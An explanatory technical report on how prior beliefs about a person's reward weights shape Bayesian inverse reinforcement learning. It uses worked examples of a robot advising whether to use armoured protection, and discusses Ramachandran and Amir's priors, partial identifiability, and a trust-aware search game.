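# Prior beliefs about human reward weights in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction

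## How a robot infers a person's values, and where the prior enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a program searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the behaviour has already been recorded and the program must infer the reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that must merge into a congested motorway. An engineer could write the car's reward function by hand, starting with a point for every action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic. But the distances to the cars in front and behind would each need a term too, and balancing the terms takes a lot of trial and error. IRL instead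 tries to extract that balance from recordings of human drivers.

Another reason for robots that work alongside people to infer rewards is that people differ. One person will spend a minute to avoid a small risk of injury and another won't. A robot that advises both can't rely on a single reward function fixed at the factory, and it may have to tell them apart from only a handful of choices. Bayesian IRL deals with this shortage of evidence by keeping a probability distribution over the person's possible reward functions and revising it after each choice. The prior is the robot's distribution before it has observed the person.

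### Rewards as weighted sums

Much of this work gives the reward function a simple form. The designer picks some features of an outcome that might matter, such as health lost or time spent. The reward is then the sum of the features, each multiplied by a number, its weight:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + wₖ × featureₖ

The robot can measure the features but doesn't know the weights, and in this literature "learning a person's values" means estimating those weights. This notion of value is narrow, but a robot can compute with it. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, describe each cell of a ten-by-ten grid with sixteen yes-or-no features that record the colours of nearby objects. Their simulated "red-lover" is an agent with a positive weight on red and a negative weight on blue.

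Two features, health lost and time lost, are enough to score outcomes for a person who is in some danger and short of time. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use these features and make their weights add up to one, so if health has weight w, time has weight 1 − w. This constraint loses little, because doubling both weights doubles every option's score without changing the ranking, and only the ratio of the weights determines which option is best. A person's values then reduce to one number, w, between 0 and 1. The higher w is, the more delay the person will accept to avoid injury, from almost none near 0 to almost any near 1.

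The robot can't simply solve for w, because a few observed actions rarely determine the reward. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a person who shows a robot how to set a table by placing a vase in the middle of it. The vase may belong in the centre, it may be allowed anywhere on the table, or it may have to stand above the cup, and one demonstration fits all three explanations. More demonstrations would not remove all the ambiguity. As Arora and Doshi note, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Something besides the behaviour has to favour some explanations over others, and in Bayesian IRL the prior does that.

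### From weights to choices

To learn from a choice, the robot needs a model of how weights produce choices. The simplest model would have people always take the option that is best for them. But then a single slip would rule out the person's real weights for good. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they pick better options more often without picking them every time. The usual rule is:

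P(option | w) = exp(β × expected reward of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × expected reward) over all the options

The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of β times the option's expected reward, where β is the rationality coefficient (also written α, κ or c). The rule averages reward over the possible outcomes because people often have to choose before they know the outcome. With only two options, the probability depends only on β and the difference between the two expected rewards.

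β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. Moving it from zero to infinity, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, takes the person from completely random choice to always choosing the best option. At the upper end the robot's inference changes character. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that each choice then acts as a hard constraint, which eliminates every reward function under which some other option would have scored higher.

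The rule is called Boltzmann rationality. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace it to Luce's axiom of choice, a theory from mathematical psychology about how people choose among separate, clearly different options. They also found a case where it predicts badly. In an online study, they asked people to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, very similar to the one already there. The rule predicts that 23% of this group would go left, because it gives each added option its own share of the probability, but 41% did.

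This defect matters for a robot arm, which has a continuum of nearly identical movements to choose from, but much less when a person faces two plainly different options. The rule is still the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's comparisons of its outputs), describes it as the standard model of human decision-making. It also notes that standard methods fix β at one value for all the feedback. A robot can therefore start with wrong assumptions about how carefully a person chooses, as well as about what they want.

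### Revising the weights after a choice

The choice rule gives the probability of a choice if we know the weights. The robot has the opposite problem, since it sees the choice and wants the weights. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior probability of w = (likelihood of the choice under w × prior probability of w) ÷ the sum of the same product over all candidate weights

For each candidate w, the robot uses the choice rule to compute the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with that w would have made the observed choice. It multiplies the likelihood by the prior probability of w, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, which the robot uses as the prior when the person makes another choice.

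*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still writes the posterior this way, and adds that it can be calculated exactly only in a few special cases, so practical methods approximate it. A problem with three candidate weights and one choice is small enough to solve exactly.

### One building, one choice

The following example is a calculation made for this report, not an experimental result. It takes its costs, threat level and rationality coefficient from a simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024). In that simulation, a robot recommends an action and the person's trust in the robot affects what they do, whereas the person in this example chooses alone.

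A person is about to enter a building that holds a threat with probability d. If they walk straight in and the threat is there, they lose 10 units of health. If they use an armoured robot for protection they lose no health, but deploying it costs 10 units of time whether or not there was anything to fear. With health weight w and time weight 1 − w, the expected rewards are:

with protection: −10 × (1 − w)

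without protection: −10 × d × w

Protection is better when 10(1 − w) < 10dw, which simplifies to w > 1/(1 + d). If the threat is certain (d = 1), the threshold is 0.5, so anyone who cares more about health than time should take the robot. As d falls towards zero, the threshold rises towards 1, and almost nobody should take it.

When d = 0.7, the threshold is about 0.59. A person whose health weight w is 0.3 or 0.5 would do better to walk in, while a person whose weight is 0.8 would do better to use protection. The expected reward of protection minus that of walking in is 17w − 10, or −4.9, −1.5 and 3.6 for the three weights. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the choice rule gives probabilities of about 0.007, 0.18 and 0.97 that the person uses protection.

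The person uses protection. Under a flat prior, which gives each candidate one third, the posterior probability of w = 0.8 is 0.97 divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, or about 0.84. The table also shows the results for two other priors. The names "informed" and "mistaken" are based on the assumption that the person's real weight is 0.8.

| Prior | Probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 before the choice | Mean weight before | Probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 after the choice | Mean weight after |
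|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.53 | 0.006, 0.157, 0.837 | 0.75 |
| Informed | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.001, 0.051, 0.948 | 0.78 |
| Mistaken | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.037, 0.262, 0.700 | 0.70 |

A single choice raises the probability of the real weight, 0.8, from 0.10 under the mistaken prior to 0.70. Most of the remaining probability is on 0.5, although the mistaken prior put most of its probability on 0.3. That prior favoured 0.3 over 0.8 by seven to one, but the observed choice is about 132 times as likely under 0.8 as under 0.3, so the odds become roughly nineteen to one in favour of 0.8. The choice is only 5.3 times as likely under 0.8 as under 0.5, so prior odds of two to one for 0.5 become 2.7 to one for 0.8. A choice separates people with very different weights much more easily than people with similar weights, so the prior keeps its influence for longer when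 the weights are similar.

How strongly a prior affects the posterior also depends on the rationality coefficient and the scale of the costs. If the robot assumes a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 1, it models a much more erratic person. The three likelihoods become 0.38, 0.46 and 0.59, so the choice provides very little information. The probability of the real weight rises only from 0.10 to 0.14 under the mistaken prior, and from one third to 0.41 under the flat one. At a coefficient of zero, the likelihoods would all be one half, and the posterior would equal the prior however long the robot watched. Multiplying both costs by ten has the same effect on the probabilities as multiplying the coefficient by ten, so the costs' units matter too.

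### The mean or the most probable value

To choose an action, a robot usually reduces the posterior distribution to a single estimate of the person's reward weights. This can be the posterior mean, which averages the candidate weights in proportion to their probability, or the most probable candidate, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Bhat and colleagues use the mean, while Brown and colleagues have their robot act on the most probable reward.

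In the example, the most probable weight after the choice is 0.8 under all three priors, while the means are 0.75, 0.78 and 0.70. In another building with d = 0.7, the robot recommends protection whichever prior and estimate it uses, because all of these values are above the threshold of 0.59. In a safer building with d = 0.3, the threshold rises to about 0.77. A robot that uses the most probable weight still recommends protection under every prior. A robot that uses the mean recommends protection only if it began with the informed prior, which gives a mean of 0.78, and otherwise tells the person to walk in.

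The robot that used the most probable value gave the better advice because the real weight is 0.8, but that doesn't make its method better. A robot with the flat prior doesn't know that the weight is 0.8 and has to allow for the one chance in six that it is lower. Expected reward in this task is a straight-line function of w, so averaging the reward over the posterior gives the same answer as using the mean weight. Averaged over what the robot believes, walking in is slightly better. Ramachandran and Amir proved more generally, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), that the plan that is best for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss.

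In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward rather than the posterior mean. They object that the mean averages over every reward function, including infinitely many that would have produced different behaviour from what the robot saw. They give an example with five positions in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always jumps back to the left end. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so the best plan is to try to move right from every position, and the demonstrator does this. A learner then has to infer the two rewards. Even with bell-shaped priors centred on the true values, the best plan for the posterior mean chooses the jump at the left end. With a uniform prior, it chooses the wrong action in two positions. The most probable reward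 reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in both cases.

These results don't contradict each other because they answer different questions. The theorem concerns expected loss over the whole posterior, and a noisy choice rule always allows that the demonstrator was making mistakes. Choi and Kim want a reward that agrees with what the demonstrator did. If one is sure that the demonstrator never errs, the more natural fix seems to be a higher rationality coefficient, which removes the inconsistent rewards before averaging. For a robot that advises fallible people, the mean seems the more sensible default. However, improbable weights then still affect the robot's decisions, and a bad prior makes some of the wrong weights more probable than they should be.

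### What the prior is for

A prior has two uses. The first is to give inference a starting point, since Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by a prior. Bhat and Shi state that their algorithm needs a prior distribution to start. The robotic blimp in *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses pushes and spoken directions such as "go left" to infer where a person wants it to go. Before it receives any of these, its program creates a large set of guesses and divides them among the possible destinations according to how plausible each destination is. Those plausibilities might come from a model that interprets the scene, from the time of day, or from an operator. Each push or command then reweights the guesses. The blimp infers a destination and a style of movement, while the robots in the other examples infer reward weights, but the prior plays the same role.

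Second, the prior guides the robot until it has learned something. If the robot in the building example must advise the person at the first door, it has seen no choices and can only use the prior mean. With the informed prior, that mean is 0.69, and the robot correctly recommends protection. The mean is 0.39 with the mistaken prior and 0.53 with the flat prior. Both are below the threshold for recommending protection, so the robot recommends walking in. For a person whose weight is 0.8, walking in has an expected cost of 5.6, compared with 2 for protection, so following the robot's advice under either prior raises their expected cost by 3.6.

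A prior can work decently as a starting point for inference but badly as a guide to the first decision. With the flat prior, the robot puts a probability of 0.84 on the real weight after a single choice, which is between the results for the other two priors. But its first decision is no better than with a prior that was badly wrong. The flat prior is neutral over the weights but not over the recommendations, because two of the three candidate weights fall below the threshold that determines what the robot recommends. Spreading the prior evenly over every weight from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, since the mean would be 0.5, which is still below the threshold.

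A flat prior can still be reasonable. Researchers mostly choose one because they have no data about what people want. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) puts a uniform prior on how altruistic an agent is, to cover the entire range, and suggests a more informative prior centred on egoism when empirical data exist. Bhat and Shi also say that their uniform prior represents a lack of data.

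An informed prior, even one that is accurate about people in general, can be wrong about the individual the robot meets. Suppose 70% of the people who do this job have a health weight of 0.8, as in the informed prior, and one in ten has a weight of 0.3. For someone with the lower weight, using protection has an expected reward of −7 and walking in without it has an expected reward of −2.1. Following the advice that was correct for their colleagues would therefore lower this person's expected reward by 4.9.

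The single-door example leaves open what robots with different priors infer from the same behaviour, how quickly evidence outweighs a bad prior when people choose noisily and one choice may reveal little, and whether learning still helps when the prior was already good. At d = 0.7, seeing the careful person choose improves the informed-prior robot's estimate of the weight from 0.69 to 0.78 but doesn't change its advice, so the person gains nothing.

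## The first Bayesian algorithm and its choice of priors

Bayesian IRL began with a 2007 conference paper by Ramachandran and Amir. Earlier algorithms searched for the one reward function that explained an expert's behaviour, but Ramachandran and Amir thought there was usually too little information to identify it. Their example, like the demonstration with the vase, has three explanations, because the expert takes an action that can lead to any of three states and a high reward at any one of them would account for the action.

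Researchers now use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as every goal that the expert could have had. The expert's course of action must score at least as well as each alternative, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the resulting set as a polytope, a region with flat sides. An optimal expert's behaviour shows only that the rewards lie somewhere in this region. Choosing among them is left to the prior, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes as a preference among rewards.

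### The posterior over whole reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir give every state its own reward, which amounts to a weighted sum with one feature per state. Their learner's input is a list of states and the action the expert took in each. They assume the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, so that each action depends only on the current state. The second assumption lets them multiply the likelihoods of the actions together.

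Actions in such an environment have later consequences, so the immediate reward isn't enough to score them. Ramachandran and Amir use Q*, the total reward the expert can expect after taking the action and then acting optimally, with later rewards discounted. The posterior is:

posterior probability of R ∝ exp(α × sum of Q* over the observed actions) × prior probability of R

Here α is the rationality coefficient. The choice at the door in the protection task is the special case of a single decision with nothing after it.

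The choice rule divides by a sum over all the available options, and that sum depends on R. Ramachandran and Amir fold it into a constant, and their proof about sampling speed treats the constant as the same for every reward function. Raising the reward of every state by the same amount doesn't change the expert's behaviour, but it raises every Q*, so the formula without the divisor makes the higher rewards more probable. Anyone who programs it literally adds an unintended preference for high rewards. Choi and Kim, and Brown and colleagues, avoid this problem by writing out the divisor.

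### Five priors and the beliefs behind them

Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution when they have no other information. They suggest several distributions, depending on the kind of problem.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recommends a uniform prior for people who are "completely agnostic". This prior spreads each state's reward evenly and independently between −Rmax and Rmax. Someone who doesn't want to specify a maximum can give every real number the same density, although this "improper" prior doesn't add up to one. Even the bounded version implies a strong belief about the rewards taken together. If Rmax is 1, each reward has a 10% chance of being within 0.1 of zero. In an environment with ten states, the chance that at least nine have rewards this small is about one in 110 million. The uniform prior therefore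 nearly rules out environments where only one state matters much, even though many real tasks are like that.

For tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which peak at zero. The Gaussian's log density falls with the square of the reward and the Laplacian's with its absolute value, so the Laplacian penalizes a few large rewards less. For two states whose rewards sum to 2, the Laplacian gives the same density to rewards of 2 and 0 as to rewards of 1 and 1, while a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives 2 and 0 only 0.37 times the density of 1 and 1.

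The Beta prior is for planning problems, where most states have low or negative rewards and a few goal states have high ones. Its density is high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. As printed, though, the density is symmetric and runs from 0 to Rmax, so the lowest and highest tenths of the range each hold about 20% of the probability. High rewards are therefore as likely as low ones, and negative rewards are impossible. Matching the belief that Ramachandran and Amir describe would require different exponents at the two ends and a shifted range.

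The Ising prior drops the assumption that rewards are independent. It comes from physics, where it models magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to line up:

prior probability of R ∝ exp(−J × sum of R(s)R(s′) over neighbouring states − H × sum of R(s) over all states)

J sets how strongly the rewards of neighbouring states influence each other, and H moves the rewards up or down overall. With the minus sign as printed, neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards only when J is negative. If J is −0.5 and H is zero, two neighbours with rewards of 1 and 1 are about 2.7 times as probable as two with rewards of 1 and −1. This prior is the only one of the five that can represent the belief that good states cluster together.

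### Sampling, and what the experiments showed

The posterior for an environment with 1,000 states is a distribution over 1,000 numbers. Ramachandran and Amir found its mean too hard to derive even under the uniform prior, so they estimated it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function on a grid and finds the best policy for it. It then picks a neighbouring reward function at random and checks whether the policy is still the best. If it isn't, a few rounds of a standard planning method usually repair it. The algorithm always moves to the neighbour if the neighbour has the higher posterior probability. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current reward function's. Over many steps, it visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so the average of those it visits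 estimates the posterior mean.

The uniform prior is the only one for which Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of states, and the proof requires Rmax to shrink as states are added. They say this is hardly a restriction, because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the best policy. However, shrinking the rewards has the same effect on the likelihood as lowering α, so the posterior stays closer to the prior.

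The main experiment simulated two imperfect experts in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian. One expert learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL with a uniform prior recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm and produced policies that lost less reward. It did so even though the uniform prior didn't match the Gaussian that generated the rewards. The experiment didn't measure how much a correct prior would have helped.

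A second experiment compared priors directly, using a simple adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of facts, such as where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir expected neighbouring states to have similar rewards. For instance, whether the door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure chest. They generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and ran their algorithm with an Ising, a uniform and a Gaussian prior.

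The Ising prior gave the lowest error in the inferred rewards. The paper calls the improvement significant but shows it only in a graph, with no statistical test and no values for J and H. It also measures only the error in the rewards, so we can't tell whether the agent would have played any better. I expect a prior that contains true facts about the structure of a problem to help, and the experiment is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how much.

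### Algorithms that never mention a prior

Most earlier IRL algorithms had no explicit prior, but Choi and Kim showed in 2011 that many of them had an implicit one. The most probable reward function maximises the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior. A typical non-Bayesian algorithm maximises a measure of how well a reward function fits the behaviour, minus a penalty on reward functions that its designers consider implausible. The two problems are identical if the fit is treated as the log-likelihood and the penalty as the negative log of the prior. A penalty on squared weights is then equivalent to a Gaussian prior, and no penalty is equivalent to a uniform prior.

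Choi and Kim prove that five IRL algorithms are equivalent to maximum a posteriori estimation with particular priors and likelihoods. Four of them correspond to a uniform prior, including maximum-entropy IRL and the version of Ng and Russell's method that learns from sampled behaviour. The fifth, a simplified form of maximum margin planning, corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved a similar result for a different algorithm of Ng and Russell's, which requires the expert's complete optimal policy and corresponds to a Laplacian prior. The equivalence is loose because Choi and Kim allow any measure of fit to serve as a log-likelihood, even if it is not a believable model of how people choose, but a designer who leaves out the prior still implicitly chooses one.

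They also measured how much the choice matters. Their simulated expert moved around a grid divided into square regions, each with its own true weight drawn from a Gaussian. The learner was given ten runs of 50 steps. The table gives results for the most probable weights inferred under a uniform prior and under the Gaussian that generated the true weights. "Value lost" is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, calculated with the true weights.

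| Grid | Weights to learn | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, true Gaussian | Value lost, uniform | Value lost, true Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 |

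The true prior cuts the error in the weights by a factor of five to seven in every row. The data alone were unlikely to achieve this, since in the last row every cell has its own weight and 500 steps can't reach even half of the 1,024 cells. Better estimates of the weights usually lead to better decisions, but not always. The true prior reduces the value lost in five rows and slightly increases it in the first. When Choi and Kim used the posterior mean instead, the true prior made the policy worse in two of the four cases they could compute.

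The uniform prior remained popular. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors from the 2007 paper and then assumes the uniform one. Brown and colleagues did the same in 2019, but noted that other priors could incorporate knowledge about the task or the demonstrator.

### Uniform on which scale?

A uniform prior favors different preferences depending on which quantity it is uniform over. In the protection task, a prior that is uniform on the health weight w gives a probability of one third that health counts more than twice as much as time, because that requires w to be above 2/3. The designer could instead ask how many units of time the person would give up to save one unit of health, and spread the prior evenly over answers from 0 to 10. Or the designer could ask how many units of health the person would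 give up to save one unit of time. The table converts each prior back into health weights and gives the robot's first recommendation when the threat has a probability of 0.7.

| Quantity with the uniform prior | Probability that health counts more than twice as much as time | Mean health weight | First recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health weight, 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Walk in |
| Time given up per unit of health, 0 to 10 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Use protection |
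| Health given up per unit of time, 0 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | Walk in |
| Logarithm of the ratio, from 1:10 to 10:1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | Walk in |

All four priors are "flat", and the designer of each could claim to know nothing about the person. Yet the probability in the second column ranges from 5% to 80%, and one prior leads to different advice from the other three.

The choice of units has the same effect. Suppose the robot measures time in seconds and has a uniform prior on w. The prior then gives a 33% probability that a point of health is worth more than two seconds. If an engineer changes the unit to minutes and keeps the same uniform prior, that probability becomes 97%. Arora and Doshi cite a proof by Neu and colleagues that the accuracy of IRL depends closely on how the designer scales the features, even when the features are correct.

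The logarithmic scale treats health and time symmetrically, and a change of units only shifts it. But it still needs limits, and wider limits put more probability on people who care about almost nothing but health or almost nothing but time. A designer has to choose a prior on any scale, but can at least do so openly, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) does by defining its priors and then deriving the average reward in the feasible set under them. Checking what a prior implies about people's choices before using it would also help, because it is easier to judge whether 80% of people would wait two minutes to avoid an injury than whether a density looks neutral.

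### When more data doesn't remove the prior

Enough data will outweigh a careless prior only if the data can distinguish between the possible weights. In the protection task, a perfectly rational person uses protection only if w exceeds 1/(1 + d), where d is the probability of a threat. Since d can't be more than 1, this threshold is never below 0.5. People with health weights of 0.2 and 0.4 therefore both go through every door without protection. Each choice is equally likely under both weights, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probability. If the prior made 0.2 three times as probable as 0.4, the posterior will too, even after a thousand doors.

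Within the task this does no harm, because both people want the same advice. It matters when the robot uses the weights outside it. Suppose a faster armoured robot takes 5 units of time instead of 10. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2d), which is one third when the threat is certain, so the person with a weight of 0.4 should use protection and the person with 0.2 should not. The robot's advice then depends on the prior, and the thousand earlier choices have no influence on it. If the prior favoured 0.2 by three to one, the mean weight is 0.25 and the robot advises walking in without protection. If it favoured 0.4 by three to one, the mean is 0.35 and the robot advises using protection.

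Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study the general problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward function is partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. They work out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. If the expert is perfectly optimal, the data cannot reveal any change that keeps the same actions optimal. If the expert is noisily rational, only two kinds of change are undetectable. One adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Their results also suggest combining behaviour from several environments to reduce this ambiguity. For example, observing a few doors with the faster robot would be enough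 to distinguish 0.2 from 0.4.

A person who makes mistakes reveals more about their reward weights than one who doesn't, because the choice rule makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose. With a rationality coefficient of 1 and a certain threat, a person with a weight of 0.4 uses protection by mistake at about 12% of doors, while a person with a weight of 0.2 does so at about one door in 400. A hundred doors would usually be enough to tell them apart.

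This works only if the noise model is right. Suppose a person with a weight of 0.2 misreads the display at 12% of doors, for reasons unrelated to health or time. At doors with a certain threat, the robot would infer a weight of 0.4. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) puts a prior on the person's policy as well as on the reward, which lets the designer be unsure about the noise but adds another prior to justify.

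Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with the noisily rational model still ranks all policies correctly if its rationality coefficient is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. The learner compensates for the wrong coefficient by scaling the whole reward up or down. A robot whose weights must add up to one can't do that, so the constraint is convenient when the coefficient is known, but a wrong coefficient can distort the inferred weights. For example, if the person's weight for health is 0.2 and their coefficient is one third, while the robot assumes 1, they use protection at 12% of the doors where the threat is certain, and the robot again infers 0.4. Without the constraint, the robot could have fitted the person's choices at every threat level with weights of 0.067 for health and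 0.267 for time, which have the correct ratio of one to four.

Skalse and Abate show that a better prior isn't guaranteed to resolve what behaviour leaves open. If two rewards produce identical behaviour, any rule for choosing between them must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them when the rewards call for different actions. This is a worst-case result, and a prior can still help with questions that behaviour can't answer. If people with a weight of 0.4 are three times as common as people with a weight of 0.2, a prior that reflects this will lead the robot to infer the right weight for three out of four of them. But the robot can't tell from such behaviour when it has inferred the wrong one.

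Economists have studied the same situation in their own models. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that the posterior concentrates on the set of values the data allow, but its shape within that set can depend on the prior no matter how much data there is. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, add that data can still inform a quantity they don't identify if the prior links it to one they do. If a robot's prior assumed that hurried people walk faster, the robot could use walking speed to choose between 0.2 and 0.4, but this would rely on its designer's assumption.

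Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, find that with large samples the usual Bayesian interval leaves out some of the values consistent with the data, so it can look more precise than the evidence justifies. They recommend reporting the interval together with an estimate of the whole set of consistent values and information about the prior within that set. In the protection task, the robot would report that the person's health weight is below 0.5, and that its estimate of 0.25 or 0.35 comes from the prior.

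## A search task in which the robot starts with a flat prior

In the one-building example, a robot with a flat prior gave a careful person bad advice at the first door. A robot that advises the same person many times can recover from this if the person's choices reveal their weights while the person is still listening. A University of Michigan-led group studied such a robot in a video game where a soldier searches a town for gunmen. They compared robots that keep their starting weights with one that starts with a flat prior, learns the person's weights, and acts on what it learns.

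### Forty sites

The game first appeared in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), in which 45 people each searched 100 houses. In the later version, which Bhat and Shi describe, the participant plays the soldier and searches 40 sites in a row. A drone scans each site and reports the probability that a threat is inside. The screen also shows the average search time with and without an armoured robot. A second robot then recommends either using the armoured robot for protection or walking in without it, and the participant decides. From here on, "the robot" means the one that makes recommendations.

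Deploying protection takes about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduces health by 5 points. Participants have 25 minutes for the whole mission. After each site, they learn whether there was a threat and move a slider between 0 and 100 to rate their trust in the recommendations. The clock stops while they do this.

Participants are told to limit the damage to the soldier and to finish quickly, but not how to weigh health against time. Each participant has to choose their own trade-off, which the robot represents with the health weight w.

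### How advice changes trust

The group models trust as a quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α ÷ (α + β). A successful recommendation adds a fixed amount vˢ to α, which raises the mean, and a failed one adds vᶠ to β, which lowers it. People differ in how much they trust the robot at the start and how strongly they react to successes and failures, so the robot uses each person's slider ratings to estimate their own starting values of α and β and the two step sizes.

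A recommendation succeeds if following it gives the person at least as much reward as doing the opposite, given what was really inside the building. The result depends on the person's weights. With the costs from the one-building example, it works out as follows:

| Recommendation | Threat inside | No threat inside |
|---|---|---|
| Use protection | Succeeds if w is 0.5 or more | Fails, unless w is 1 |
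| Walk in | Succeeds if w is 0.5 or less | Succeeds |

This rule scores advice by its outcome, even when the advice was sensible given the scan. Suppose the scan gives a 30% chance of a threat and the person's health weight is 0.8. Protection is the better choice because the weight is above the threshold of 0.77. But 70% of the time there is no threat, and the robot's correct advice to use protection counts as a failure.

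People seem to judge roughly like this. In the 2022 study by Bhat and colleagues, the model predicted participants' trust ratings with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. One group of participants had fairly high trust that changed predictably, while a group of "disbelievers" had low trust that was just as predictable. The trust of a third group, the "oscillators", changed too quickly for the model to follow.

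The rule also ignores the size of a success or failure, so advice that harmed the person a little counts the same as advice that harmed them a lot. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) proposes a continuous reward instead. It also argues against hand-built performance measures, because choosing the weights for each task takes a lot of work and a deep understanding of it.

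### What a choice reveals when the person may just be following advice

Someone who follows a recommendation may agree with it, or may simply trust the robot. The choice rule from the earlier sections covers only people who decide alone, so the group adds trust to it. With probability t, the person's current level of trust, they do what the robot recommends. Otherwise they ignore it and choose noisily rationally. If q is the probability that they would have picked the recommended action by themselves, then:

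probability of following the recommendation = t + (1 − t) × q

probability of rejecting it = (1 − t) × (1 − q)

These are the likelihoods for Bayes' rule, and only q depends on the candidate weight. When the person rejects a recommendation, the factor 1 − t is the same for every weight and cancels out, so the robot learns exactly as much as if the person had chosen alone. When the person follows a recommendation, t weakens the evidence about the weight.

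The three candidate weights from the one-building example (0.3, 0.5 and 0.8) show how much difference this makes. The threat probability is again 0.7, the rationality coefficient is 1, and the flat prior gives each weight a probability of one third. The last two columns show the probability, after a single choice, that the weight is 0.8.

| Recommendation | Person's choice | Trust of 0.4 | Trust of 0.8 |
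|---|---|---|---|
| Use protection | Uses protection | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Use protection | Walks in | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Walk in | Uses protection | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Walk in | Walks in | 0.18 | 0.29 |

A robot that people trust therefore learns slowly. If it wrongly tells a careful person to walk in and the person obeys, it takes their obedience as weak evidence that they don't mind the risk. A person with a weight of 0.8 rejects this bad advice only 19% of the time when their trust is 0.8, but 58% of the time when it is 0.4. The robot tends to correct its mistake in this model, because bad advice lowers trust, people with lower trust reject advice more often, and the robot learns a lot from each rejection.

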